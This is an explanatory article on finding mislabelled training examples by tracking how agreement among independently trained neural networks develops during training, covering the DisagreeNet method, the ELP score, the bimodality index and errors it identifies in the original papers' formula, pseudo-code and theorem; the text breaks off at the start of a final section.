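# Finding mislabelled training examples from how agreement among independently trained networks develops

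## Wrong labels and why networks memorise them

Image and text classifiers need large labelled datasets, which people usually build cheaply by paying crowd workers a few cents or by taking the label from the text beside a picture. Both methods introduce errors. One way to find the errors is to train several neural networks separately on the same data and record when each network begins to predict each example's given label. The networks tend to learn correct labels early and at about the same time, but learn wrong labels later and at different times. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) used this difference to develop a detection method called DisagreeNet in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks and the Identification of Noisy Labels*.

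### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The standard small example is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and hold out the other 10,000 for testing. For each photograph, the network produces ten raw scores, or logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials.

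Training also needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network puts on the given label. The given label is the one in the training set, whether right or wrong. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets a raw score of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for everything else. Softmax puts 78% on cat and 11% on dog. If the given label is "cat" the loss is 0.25, and if it is "dog" the loss is 2.25. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a batch of images. One full pass through the training set is an epoch, and a training run often lasts a hundred epochs or more.

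This procedure does not check whether labels are right. A clean example has the right label. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" is a mislabelled (or noisy) example, and every epoch pushes the network a little further towards predicting "dog" for that picture.

### Where wrong labels come from

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) names human error, ambiguous data and automatic labelling as the main sources of error. Clothing1M, a set of about a million photographs from shopping websites, is an example of automatic labelling. According to the survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), its makers searched the text around each photograph for the names of 14 kinds of garment. If exactly one name appeared, they used it as the label, and otherwise they discarded the photograph. The labels therefore depend on the sellers' wording, and *Symmetric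 Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) notes that some pairs, such as knitwear and sweater, are often confused. In *CleanNet* (2017), Lee, He and colleagues built Food-101N in a similar way, using the names of 101 dishes to collect 310,000 pictures from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor.

The wrong labels in CIFAR-10N come from human error instead. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, label each CIFAR-10 training photograph, at a base rate of three cents for ten pictures. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the photographs, and a single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time. Wei and colleagues built several label sets from these answers, and those with the fewest and the most errors are used most often.

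| Dataset | Images | Classes | Origin of the labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 50,000 | 10 | Majority vote of three workers | 9% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 50,000 | 10 | A wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40% |
| Clothing1M | about 1 million | 14 | Keyword in the text around a shop photograph | about 38% |
| Food-101N | 310,000 | 101 | Web search for the name of a dish | about 18% to 20% |

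The error rates for Clothing1M and Food-101N are estimates from subsets of labels that people checked by hand. That is probably why the Food-101N estimates differ. Lee and colleagues put the rate at 20%, while the 2024 survey gives 18.4%. The CIFAR-10N rates measure disagreement with the official CIFAR-10 labels, which contain a few errors themselves. The 40% version is a stress test that deliberately uses the worst of three answers, which no real labelling project would do.

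### Three kinds of label noise

Because the true label is often unknown, many researchers corrupt a clean dataset themselves so that they know exactly which labels are wrong. The simplest method is symmetric noise, which draws the wrong label evenly from all the other classes. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, about 1,000 of the 5,000 cat photographs get a wrong label, roughly 111 in each of the nine other classes. Some experimenters draw from all ten classes, so the new label is sometimes the true one. At a nominal rate ρ with N classes, the real share of wrong labels is then ρ(N − 1)/N (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*), so a nominal 20% on CIFAR-10 means 18%.

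With asymmetric noise, all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. For example, some trucks are labelled "automobile" but none are labelled "frog". One common version, pairflip, gives each affected example the label of the next class on the list. Shwartz and colleagues describe asymmetric noise as much harder than symmetric noise. This may be because consistent errors look much more like a pattern worth learning. At 20% symmetric noise, 4,000 cats are labelled "cat" and no wrong label has more than about 111 cats. At 20% asymmetric noise, 4,000 trucks are labelled "truck" and 1,000 are labelled "automobile". Above 50%, most trucks would have the wrong label, and the data alone could no longer show which label was true.

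Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the example itself. Almost everyone recognises a truck in a sharp side view, but many people mislabel one seen from behind in a dark image 32 pixels across. Wei and colleagues tested whether human errors are of this kind. They sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar pictures and calculated how often workers gave each wrong label in each cluster. If errors depended only on the class, these rates would be similar across clusters, as they were when the team generated artificial noise with the same average rates. With the human labels, the rates differed by far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

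Some of these human "errors" are reasonable labels for pictures that fit two classes. CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes, includes photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but the workers tended to choose "man". Any method that flags such a picture has found a real problem with the data, although neither label is wrong in the ordinary sense.

### Memorisation, and what comes before it

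By the end of training, a large network's predictions match nearly all the given labels, including the wrong ones, so looking for examples where the two disagree does not work as a way to find wrong labels.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can memorise random labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The networks also fitted every training set perfectly when the team corrupted only some of the labels. Final training accuracy therefore can't be used to tell how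 many labels are wrong, or which ones.

A random label follows no pattern, so a network can fit it only by memorising it. Memorising means fitting the given label of one example without learning a pattern that carries over to others.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks learned general patterns first and fitted noise later. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for one epoch, 100 times, with new random starting weights and a new shuffling of the data each time. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and misclassified others in nearly every run, so some examples are easier than others, whatever the starting point. On random data the differences were much smaller. They then gave 20% to 80% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before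 accuracy on the training set was high, and then fell as training continued.

This may happen because the 4,000 correctly labelled cats all push the weights in roughly the same direction, towards whatever cats have in common. The 111 cats labelled "frog" push against them, but there are too few to have much effect at first. The network fits their wrong labels only when the loss on the clean cats is nearly zero and those cats have almost stopped pushing. This argument is a sketch, not a proof, but it fits the experiments and also explains why 1,000 trucks with the same wrong label are a bigger problem.

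Baygorrea and Gomes measured memorisation directly in a simple network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with artificially wrong labels. They looked at how much the network's predictions depended on the wrong labels once the true digit was known. On the training images, this dependence grew as the network fitted more of the wrong labels. On test images with fresh wrong labels drawn in the same way, it stayed near zero, as expected, because a network cannot predict random errors it has never seen.

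Networks can also learn general patterns before noise in tasks other than image classification. In the experiments in *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from a training set with some false sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. At first the models gave the correct answers to these sums about as often as to sums they had never seen, and only later began to reproduce the false answers.

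Early in training, then, when a network's prediction disagrees with a label, the prediction is often more reliable. Three results from the past few years limit how far we can rely on this.

Networks do not always fit clean labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 with some wrong answers mixed in, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones in the first epochs. The same happened on MNIST. Both experiments used full-batch training, which computes each step from the whole training set at once, and Liu and Lu argue that a wrong label can then exert a stronger pull per example than a clean one. Most image classifiers train on small batches, so I don't think this overturns the usual picture, but fitting clean labels first is only a tendency of common training methods.

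Memorising wrong labels does not always harm a network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs plus 1,400 photographs of automobiles, each randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the automobiles. Larger, deeper ones reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted every random label. Watching for a drop in test accuracy is therefore not a reliable way to detect wrong labels, because a large network may memorise them all without one.

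Human labelling errors harm training more than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and on artificial noise with the same class-by-class error rates. Test accuracy was 9 points lower with the human labels, and the network memorised the wrong labels more readily. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading pictures, where the wrong label is partly plausible. Most published tests of detection methods use artificial noise, so the methods probably work less well on human errors than their scores suggest.

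### Counting, flagging and training are separate tasks

Shwartz and colleagues split the work on a noisy dataset into three tasks: estimating how many labels are wrong, identifying which ones, and training a good classifier despite them. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, if 10,000 of 50,000 photographs have wrong labels, a method that flags 10,000 photographs but is right about only half of them gets the number exactly right but misses half of the wrong labels.

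A network can learn to classify well from a dataset with wrong labels without first identifying which labels are wrong. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, ordinary training reached 77.69% test accuracy with the worst CIFAR-10N labels and 92.92% with clean labels. ELR+, a method that adds a penalty to discourage memorisation, reached 91.09% with the same bad labels, though it also used a second network and heavier data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). But someone who wants to repair the dataset or reuse it for another purpose needs to know which examples are flagged as mislabelled. Pickler and colleagues therefore treat flagging as a separate step, after which one can delete the flagged examples, keep the images without their labels, or send them to a person for relabelling.

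Precision and recall measure how well a method flags mislabelled examples. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. Suppose a method flags 12,000 of the same 50,000 photographs, and 9,000 of those are mislabelled. Precision is 9,000/12,000, or 75%, and recall is 9,000/10,000, or 90%. Deleting everything flagged would remove 3,000 correctly labelled examples and leave 1,000 mislabelled ones among the remaining 38,000, reducing the error rate from 20% to 2.6%.

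The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65, or about 0.82. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a method can't get a high F1 just by flagging every example. Doing so gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the noise rate, so the F1 is 0.17 at 9% noise, 0.33 at 20% and 0.57 at 40%. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore respectable on the aggregate CIFAR-10N labels, where the noise rate is about 9%, but barely better than flagging everything on the worst labels, where it is about 40%.

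## How agreement between networks changes as they learn

After any epoch, a single network either predicts an example's given label or predicts something else. An ensemble provides more information. This is a group of N networks that learn separately from the same data, each with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling of the examples. An example's agreement is the share of the ensemble that predicts its given label at a given epoch:

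TPA = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[fᵢ(x) = y]

Here x is the example, y is its given label, and fᵢ(x) is the class that network i predicts for x after that epoch. The term in square brackets is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise. The papers usually call this measure TPA, for "true positive agreement". The name is slightly misleading for noisy data, because predictions are compared with the given label, which may be false. Suppose ten networks are given a photograph of a cat labelled "frog". If all ten correctly predict "cat", the agreement is 0. If three of them later memorise the wrong label, the agreement rises to 0.3.

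### Moving together or independently

Suppose each of ten networks predicts the given label for half of the examples. It may or may not be the same half for every network. If it is, that half has agreement 1 and the other half has agreement 0.

If instead each network gets a random half right, independently of the others, agreement follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. With accuracy p, the chance that exactly k of the N networks predict the given label is

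P(k) = [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Under the binomial distribution, at 50% accuracy, about a quarter of the examples have agreement 0.5, and all ten networks predict the given label for only one example in 1,024. The binomial also assumes that all examples are equally easy. In real data some are easier than others, so agreement would spread out somewhat more than this even if the networks had nothing in common except the data.

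Highly accurate networks must overlap in the examples they get right. If ten networks are each right on 95% of the examples, each misses 5%, so together they miss at most 50%, and all ten must be right on at least the other half. This lower bound is zero until accuracy passes 90% for ten networks, or 80% for five. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, trained five networks at a time and compared their overlap with this bound. The networks agreed more than accuracy alone required, and still did when the team changed the batch size or the architecture (the design of the network's layers).

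### Networks learn real images in a similar order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) provide the main evidence that networks learn the same examples at about the same time, in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Agreement on a photograph is the fraction of networks that classify it correctly. Before training, agreement was close to what guessing would give. Within a few epochs, most photographs were at a peak at 0, where all 27 networks were wrong, and a small fraction were at a peak at 1, where all were right. As training continued, photographs moved from the first peak to the second, with few in between at any one time.

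For comparison, the team generated random patterns of right and wrong answers with the same accuracy as the real networks. Agreement among these patterns had a single peak that moved upwards as accuracy rose. Agreement among the real networks had two peaks, on held-out photographs as well as on the training set, so the shared order doesn't come only from fitting the same training images.

To compare the order of learning between groups of networks, Hacohen and colleagues averaged each example's agreement over the epochs. An example that every network learns early scores close to 1. They then correlated the scores from two groups:

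| First group | Second group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-50 | 13 other ResNet-50 | 0.99 |
| 27 ResNet-50 | 6 DenseNet | 0.97 |
| 27 ResNet-50 | 22 AlexNet | 0.87 |

DenseNet is a different design with similar accuracy, and AlexNet is an older and much weaker one. A correlation of 0.87 is high given that AlexNet misclassified 45% of the held-out photographs and ResNet-50 only 24%. The ResNet-50 networks first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlations between a standard network and a stripped-down version of it were 0.83 and 0.78. Different architectures therefore learn examples in a similar but not identical order.

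The order also barely depended on which training images the networks saw. The team split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained 100 networks on each part. Networks trained on different parts learned the common test set in almost the same order. Changing the learning rate, batch size or starting weights made little difference. The result also held for text, when 100 networks learned to tell which of 20 programming languages a question on the website Stack Overflow was about.

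Hacohen and colleagues note that an example's difficulty depends on the rest of the dataset, since the same picture can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. They do not explain why some examples are easier than others.

### Where the shared order breaks down

Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset on which networks learned in different orders, so they made some artificial ones. One contained striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, which differed in colour and stripe angle. The distribution of agreement among 100 networks was a single broad hump that moved slowly towards 1. In another dataset, networks had to separate points from two heavily overlapping clouds in 3,072 dimensions, and agreement looked much like that for the random patterns. The networks did learn these tasks, so training by small random steps does not by itself produce a common order.

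The data alone does not determine the order in which examples are learned either. AdaBoost is a method that adds simple classifiers one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The team ran it on CIFAR-10 with up to 100 linear classifiers and found a correlation of only 0.35 between its order of learning and that of 100 neural networks. AdaBoost is far less accurate than a network on raw pixels, but this does not seem to explain the difference. When the team gave AdaBoost features from a network already trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose sharply and the correlation fell to 0.05. If every kind of learner learned typical examples first, the two orders should have been closer.

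A third experiment, with random labels, matters most for label noise. The team shuffled the labels of the 2,500 training photographs of small mammals in CIFAR-100, which belong to five classes. The networks reached 100% training accuracy but stayed at chance on the test set, so they had only memorised the training labels. At each epoch, agreement formed a single hump around the networks' average accuracy, rather than the earlier two peaks.

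The team measured the change with a score equal to the kurtosis, which describes the tails of a distribution, minus the squared skewness and minus 1. The score is 0 if agreement takes only two values and 2 if it follows a bell curve. With the true labels, the score never went above 0.22 during training. With the shuffled labels, it never fell below 1.07 on the training set.

Every label in that experiment was random. In a real dataset with labelling errors, most labels are correct, so the networks learn shared patterns and memorise exceptions at the same time, with the same weights. It was not obvious that the networks would still memorise the exceptions independently of one another.

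### How close mislabelled examples come to independence

Shwartz and colleagues tested this on data with artificial noise, where they knew which labels were wrong. After each epoch they separated the clean examples from the mislabelled ones and calculated how often, on average, the networks predicted the given label in each group. For each group they also calculated the binomial distribution with that average, which independent networks would produce.

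The gap between the observed and the binomial distribution was measured with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. It is 0 when the two distributions match. For ten networks at 50% accuracy, the distance is 0.38 between the binomial and perfect agreement, where all ten networks are right on half the examples and all ten are wrong on the other half. The distribution for clean examples was very far from its binomial, and the distribution for mislabelled examples was much closer to its own.

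This fits the results with shuffled labels. Few other examples support a wrong label such as "frog" on a cat, so the point at which a network learns that label probably depends on its starting weights and the order of its batches.

The comparison is informative only in the middle of training, though. Before the networks have fitted any wrong labels, agreement is 0 on nearly all the mislabelled examples, and the binomial is also concentrated near 0. By the end, both are at 1. The distance is therefore small at both stages, whether or not the networks are independent. In between, independent networks would give a quite different distribution from networks that learn the same examples at the same time, so the fairly small distance there is evidence of independence.

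The result is also limited to wrong labels that follow no pattern the networks could all learn. Agreement on errors that all the networks learn in the same way would not look binomial, and such errors are a main reason the method fails.

### The bimodality index

Nobody can run the binomial test on a real dataset, because it requires knowing which labels are wrong. Shwartz and colleagues therefore also used a single number for the whole training set, the bimodality index:

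BI = √(share of examples with agreement 1) + √(share of examples with agreement 0)

The printed formula contains a mistake. Its first term counts the examples whose agreement equals N, the number of networks, but agreement is a share and can't exceed 1, so with ten networks this term would always be zero. Shwartz's master's thesis (2022), *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, which has the same title as the paper, repeats the mistake. The team's plots must come from the correct formula, because the index in them rises again late in training. With the printed formula, the index would depend only on the examples that no network has fitted, whose number is falling by then.

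If ten networks each have 50% accuracy and make errors independently, all ten are right on 1/1,024 of the examples and all ten are wrong on another 1/1,024. The index is the sum of the square roots of these fractions, 1/32 + 1/32, or 0.0625. If the ten networks are instead always right or wrong on the same examples, the index is √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, its highest possible value.

Shwartz and colleagues plotted the index for ten DenseNets on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. The index rose, fell, then rose again. The networks learned most of the clean examples during the first rise and mainly memorised wrong labels during the fall.

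To see where this shape comes from in a simplified case, suppose all ten networks learn every clean example before any of them fits a wrong label. At that point, 80% of the examples have agreement 1 and 20% have agreement 0, so the index is √0.8 + √0.2, or 1.34. After that, the index depends on how the networks fit the remaining 20%.

| Share of wrong labels that each network has fitted | Index if networks fit them independently | Index if networks fit them together |
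|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the networks memorise mislabelled examples independently, agreement on nearly all of these examples is soon between 0 and 1, and they stop counting towards the index. The index drops below 1 and recovers only when the last networks memorise them. If the networks memorise the examples together, the index declines steadily to 1 and never rises again. The second rise is therefore better evidence of independent memorisation than the fall.

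The fall alone is weak evidence, because the index also depends on accuracy. If ten networks never disagree on a clean dataset, the index falls from 1.41 to 1 as their accuracy climbs from 50% to 100%. Shwartz suggests in the thesis that a consistent drop in the index could show when overfitting occurs, meaning that accuracy on held-out data falls while accuracy on the training data still rises. A drop below 1 after the early epochs would be a safer sign, because the index can't be below 1 unless the networks are split on some examples.

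In the team's experiments, the index fell when test accuracy fell, across several kinds of noise and several datasets. The link disappeared when the networks did not overfit. This limits the use of the index on real data, since Shwartz reports that networks hardly overfit on Clothing1M, a set of shop photographs, although more than a third of its labels are probably wrong.

Some clean examples take as long to learn as mislabelled ones. On noisy data, test accuracy often recovers after dipping. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, looked at the training examples that still had a large loss during this recovery and found that most of those the network was then memorising were clean. They conclude that the network is learning difficult general patterns and irrelevant details at the same time.

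### A theorem about overfitting and agreement

Shwartz and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that overfitting lowers agreement. Deep networks are hard to analyse, so they used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. Several models start from different random weights and learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Agreement on a class has no direct equivalent when the outputs are numbers, so the team measured disagreement as the variance of the models' test errors, summed over the test examples.

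The theorem has four assumptions:

1. All models see the same training set, and its inputs vary in every direction (their covariance matrix has full rank).
2. The step size μ is small enough to ignore terms in μ².
3. The models have taken so many steps that the remaining influence of their starting weights is negligible.
4. There are enough models for their average weights to equal the expected weights.

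Under these assumptions, if the test error of every model rises at some step, disagreement rises at that step too.

For the proof, let gᵢ be the gradient of model i's training error, the direction in which that error grows fastest, and let hᵢ be the gradient of its test error. Each training step subtracts μgᵢ from the weights.

1. The step changes model i's squared test error by about −2μ(gᵢ·hᵢ). The test error therefore rises when gᵢ·hᵢ is negative, which means that the move that helps on the training set hurts on the test set.
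2. The same algebra gives the change in disagreement as about 2μ × (ḡ·h̄ − the average of gᵢ·hᵢ), where ḡ and h̄ are the averages of the gradients over all the models.
3. After many steps, the average weights are close to the weights that fit the training data best. The training gradient is zero there, so ḡ is close to zero and the term ḡ·h̄ can go.
4. What remains is −2μ × the average of gᵢ·hᵢ. If every model overfits, each product is negative, so the change in disagreement is positive.

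Step 3 of the proof is wrong. The average training gradient becomes small, but so does each model's gradient, for the same reason. Once ḡ·h̄ is small enough to drop, the term the proof keeps may be just as small.

For example, this happens in a model with a single weight. Let the best weight be 2 for the training data and 1 for the test data, and let the step size times the curvature of the error be 0.1. Each step then moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 2. Model A starts at −0.1 and model B at 0.1. In the table, test error is the squared distance from 1.

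| Steps taken | Weight of A | Weight of B | Test error of A | Test error of B | Gap between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0.100 | 1.2100 | 0.8100 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.996 | 1.091 | 0.0000 | 0.0083 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 1.096 | 1.182 | 0.0092 | 0.0332 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 1.268 | 1.338 | 0.0717 | 0.1139 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 1.745 | 1.769 | 0.5546 | 0.5914 | 0.024 |

From step 7 onwards, both test errors rise at every step. The gap between the models keeps shrinking by a tenth per step, although according to the theorem they should now move apart.

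With the curvature set to 1, each model's training gradient is its weight minus 2 and its test gradient is its weight minus 1. After step 8, the average of gᵢ·hᵢ, which the proof keeps, is −0.1179, and the product ḡ·h̄, which the proof drops, is −0.1197. Without the dropped term, the formula predicts that disagreement will rise by 0.0236 at the next step. With both terms, it predicts a fall of 0.0004, which matches the actual change.

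Replacing the two models and eight steps with the large numbers in the assumptions does not help. A thousand models, half starting at −0.1 and half at 0.1, give exactly the same averages. More steps make the problem worse. After 50 steps, both terms are about −0.0102 and differ by less than one part in ten thousand.

The labels have no effect on disagreement between linear models. When two models learn from the same training set, the labels add the same amount to both updates at every step, so they cancel out of the difference between the weights. The test labels cancel out of the difference between the errors in the same way. Replacing every training label with a random number would therefore leave the disagreement unchanged throughout training. Overfitting, however, depends heavily on the labels.

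If the training and test inputs have the same covariance matrix, disagreement between the linear models shrinks at every step, as it does with one weight. It can grow only if the two sets of inputs vary in different directions. In that case the theorem can still hold if the average weights are exactly at the training optimum, so that the dropped term is zero. This is much narrower than the paper's claim.

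Later versions keep the error. Shwartz restates the theorem in the thesis with the assumptions regrouped and drops the same term. So does *United We Stand* (Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall, 2023). Its main text describes the result as holding "under reasonable assumptions", and the full proof is in an appendix. The proof still cites an "assumption 4", although the numbered list now ends at 3. *United We Stand* appeared in the proceedings of the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI in March 2024. Its version of the theorem is the most recent, and it is false as stated. *Forget Me Not* bases its own theory on deep linear networks, which are linear models with several layers, and studies test examples that a network first gets right and later gets wrong.

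Even a correct theorem of this kind would cover only predictions on test examples, whereas finding wrong labels requires knowing when networks begin to predict the given labels of their training examples. The counterexample does not weaken the experiments with real networks, since labels do affect disagreement between deep networks, but it does mean that no proof supports them.

### Agreement on test images

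The experiments in *United We Stand* do not depend on the theorem. Stern and colleagues trained five networks on data with artificial label noise. For each test image that the networks misclassified after the last epoch, they counted how many of the five gave the same wrong answer. In many of the settings, most wrong answers came from only one or two networks. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, a majority of the networks shared more of the mistakes. Networks that have memorised wrong labels therefore often make different mistakes on new images, and a majority vote can correct some of them.

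The mistakes also change from epoch to epoch. For each test image, the team calculated each class's share of the predictions made by all five networks over all epochs. When another class had a higher share than the networks' final answer, that answer was usually wrong. This led to a rule called Max Agreement Prediction (MAP), which chooses the class with the highest share. Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

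| Dataset and noise | One network | Majority vote of five | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.4 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 67.7 | 78.5 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 59.7 | 64.0 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 47.5 | 53.4 | 57.5 |
| Clothing1M, about 38% wrong | 65.1 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| Animal-10N, about 8% wrong | 86.0 | 87.3 | 87.4 |

The majority vote and MAP use the same five networks, but the vote uses only their final predictions, while MAP uses their whole prediction history. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, using the history adds 11.5 points. The earlier predictions preserved much of what the networks had learned about these images and then lost when they memorised the wrong labels.

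The gain is much smaller on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, and it almost vanishes on Animal-10N, a set of hand-labelled photographs of easily confused animals. On Animal-10N, averaging the five networks' final probabilities gave 87.9%, slightly better than MAP. The dataset has few wrong labels, so there was less to gain from using the history. Its errors also come from people confusing animals that look alike, and networks may well make the same mistakes together from early in training.

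## Training the networks and scoring each example

Agreement separates clean from mislabelled examples best in the middle of training, but the right epoch is hard to find without already knowing which labels are wrong. Shwartz and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging agreement over the epochs, as Hacohen and colleagues did to compare the order of learning. They call the result the ensemble learning pace, or ELP:

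ELP(x, y) = (1/E) × Σₑ TPAₑ(x, y)

Here E is the number of epochs and TPAₑ is the agreement at epoch e on example x with given label y. The score is 0 if no network ever predicts the given label and 1 if every network predicts it at every epoch. A low score suggests the label is wrong.

### The procedure

1. Choose the settings for an ordinary training run. Pickler and colleagues tune theirs for accuracy on held-out examples whose labels come from the same noisy source, because a clean held-out set would itself take manual labelling.
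2. Make N copies of the network and give each its own random starting weights.
3. Train every copy on the whole training set with the given labels, including the wrong ones. Each copy goes through the data in its own random order.
4. At every epoch, record for each copy and each example whether the predicted class matches the given label.
5. For each example, count the matches over all copies and epochs and divide by N × E.

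The copies never exchange information, so they can run at the same time on separate machines. In pseudo-code:

```
matches = zeros, with one row per epoch and one column per example

for each network k = 1 to N:
    give network k new random starting weights
    for each epoch e = 0 to E − 1:
        shuffle the training set and cut it into mini-batches
        for each mini-batch:
            flip and crop its images at random
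            compute the predicted class of each image
            for each image i in the mini-batch:
                if predicted class = given label: add 1 to matches[e, i]
            update the weights of network k on this mini-batch

agreement = matches / N
ELP = average of agreement over the E rows
```

The program must keep track of each example's index i, because the order of the data changes at every epoch.

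Shwartz and colleagues' published pseudo-code mistakenly divides the counts by N × E and then averages over the epochs, which divides by E a second time. With 100 epochs, every score is 100 times too small, and none can exceed 0.01. Shwartz's thesis, *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, contains the same error. The ranking of the examples stays the same, but DisagreeNet fits two beta distributions to the scores to find a cut-off, and that fit can change when all the scores are close to 0. Dividing the counts by N alone before averaging gives the right values.

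The version in the thesis also lacks a loop over mini-batches. As written, each network draws one random batch of 32 images per epoch and so sees at most 3,200 images in 100 epochs. Shuffling the whole set each epoch and going through it once fixes this and counts every image exactly once. If batches were instead drawn at random until they added up to an epoch, any given image would be missing from about 37% of epochs and appear more than once in about 26%, so its count would depend partly on chance.

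### When to record a prediction

The paper defines agreement at epoch e using networks that have finished e epochs of training. The pseudo-code differs slightly, using the predictions each network makes for a mini-batch just before it updates its weights on that batch. Pickler and colleagues call this in-epoch recording, as opposed to post-epoch recording, in which the network is run on every example with the same weights after the epoch ends.

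In-epoch recording adds almost no computation, because training already computes these predictions. However, it compares examples under different weights. With 50,000 images and batches of 32, a network updates its weights 1,563 times per epoch, so the predictions for the last batch come from a better-trained network than those for the first. The effect is largest in the earliest epochs, when the weights change fastest. Over many epochs it should largely average out, because the images are reshuffled each epoch.

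The network also receives an augmented image, which may be a mirror image or an off-centre crop of the original. It scores a match only if it predicts the given label for that version. A network that has only just memorised one view of a cat as "frog" may still predict "cat" when the image is flipped.

A third difference is how recently the network trained on the example. With in-epoch recording, the network last trained on the image one epoch earlier on average, so its prediction shows whether it has retained a memorised label after about 1,500 updates on other images. With post-epoch recording, some images were in one of the last few batches, so the network has had few updates in which to forget their labels.

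Post-epoch recording needs an extra pass through the training set after every epoch, but it allows unaltered images and follows the definition exactly. The thesis's ablation experiments, which change one part of the method at a time, do not compare the two ways of recording, so it is unclear how much the choice matters for ELP.

### What to store, and which epochs to count

ELP itself needs only one counter per example. Storing more leaves room for later analysis at little cost. For ten networks, 100 epochs and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

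| What to store | Approximate size | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One counter per example | Under 1 MB | ELP |
| Number of matches per epoch | 5 MB | Agreement curves, ELP over any range of epochs |
| Predicted class for each network and epoch | 50 MB | Each class's share of the predictions |
| All ten raw scores for each network and epoch | 2 GB | Loss and margin as well |

Raw scores would take ten times as much space for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. Predicted classes are probably the most useful record for the space they take. Stern and colleagues classify test images by calculating each class's share of the predictions over all networks and epochs, and the same calculation on a training example could suggest a replacement for a wrong label.

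Keeping a record for each epoch also lets you choose after training which epochs to average over. Suppose a network learns a clean example at epoch 10 and a mislabelled one at epoch 70, and keeps predicting both labels from then on. Over 100 epochs their scores are 0.90 and 0.30. If training continues to epoch 200, the scores become 0.95 and 0.65. The order is the same, but the gap has halved because both examples gain a match at every extra epoch. Stopping at epoch 50 widens the gap, with scores of 0.80 and 0, but a difficult clean example that the network would have learned at epoch 55 also gets 0. Scores from runs of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

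Pickler and colleagues describe a way to choose the epochs without retraining. They train for twice the number of epochs that gives the best held-out accuracy, save the raw scores at every epoch, and then try up to 1,250 combinations of first and last epoch. To find the best combination, they need some examples with checked labels, and they try using 10%, 5% and 1% of the training set. DisagreeNet needs no checked examples, so choosing the epochs this way gives up one of its advantages.

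### Two examples with the same score

Since networks learn mislabelled examples at scattered times, one might expect ELP to measure the scatter, but it does not.

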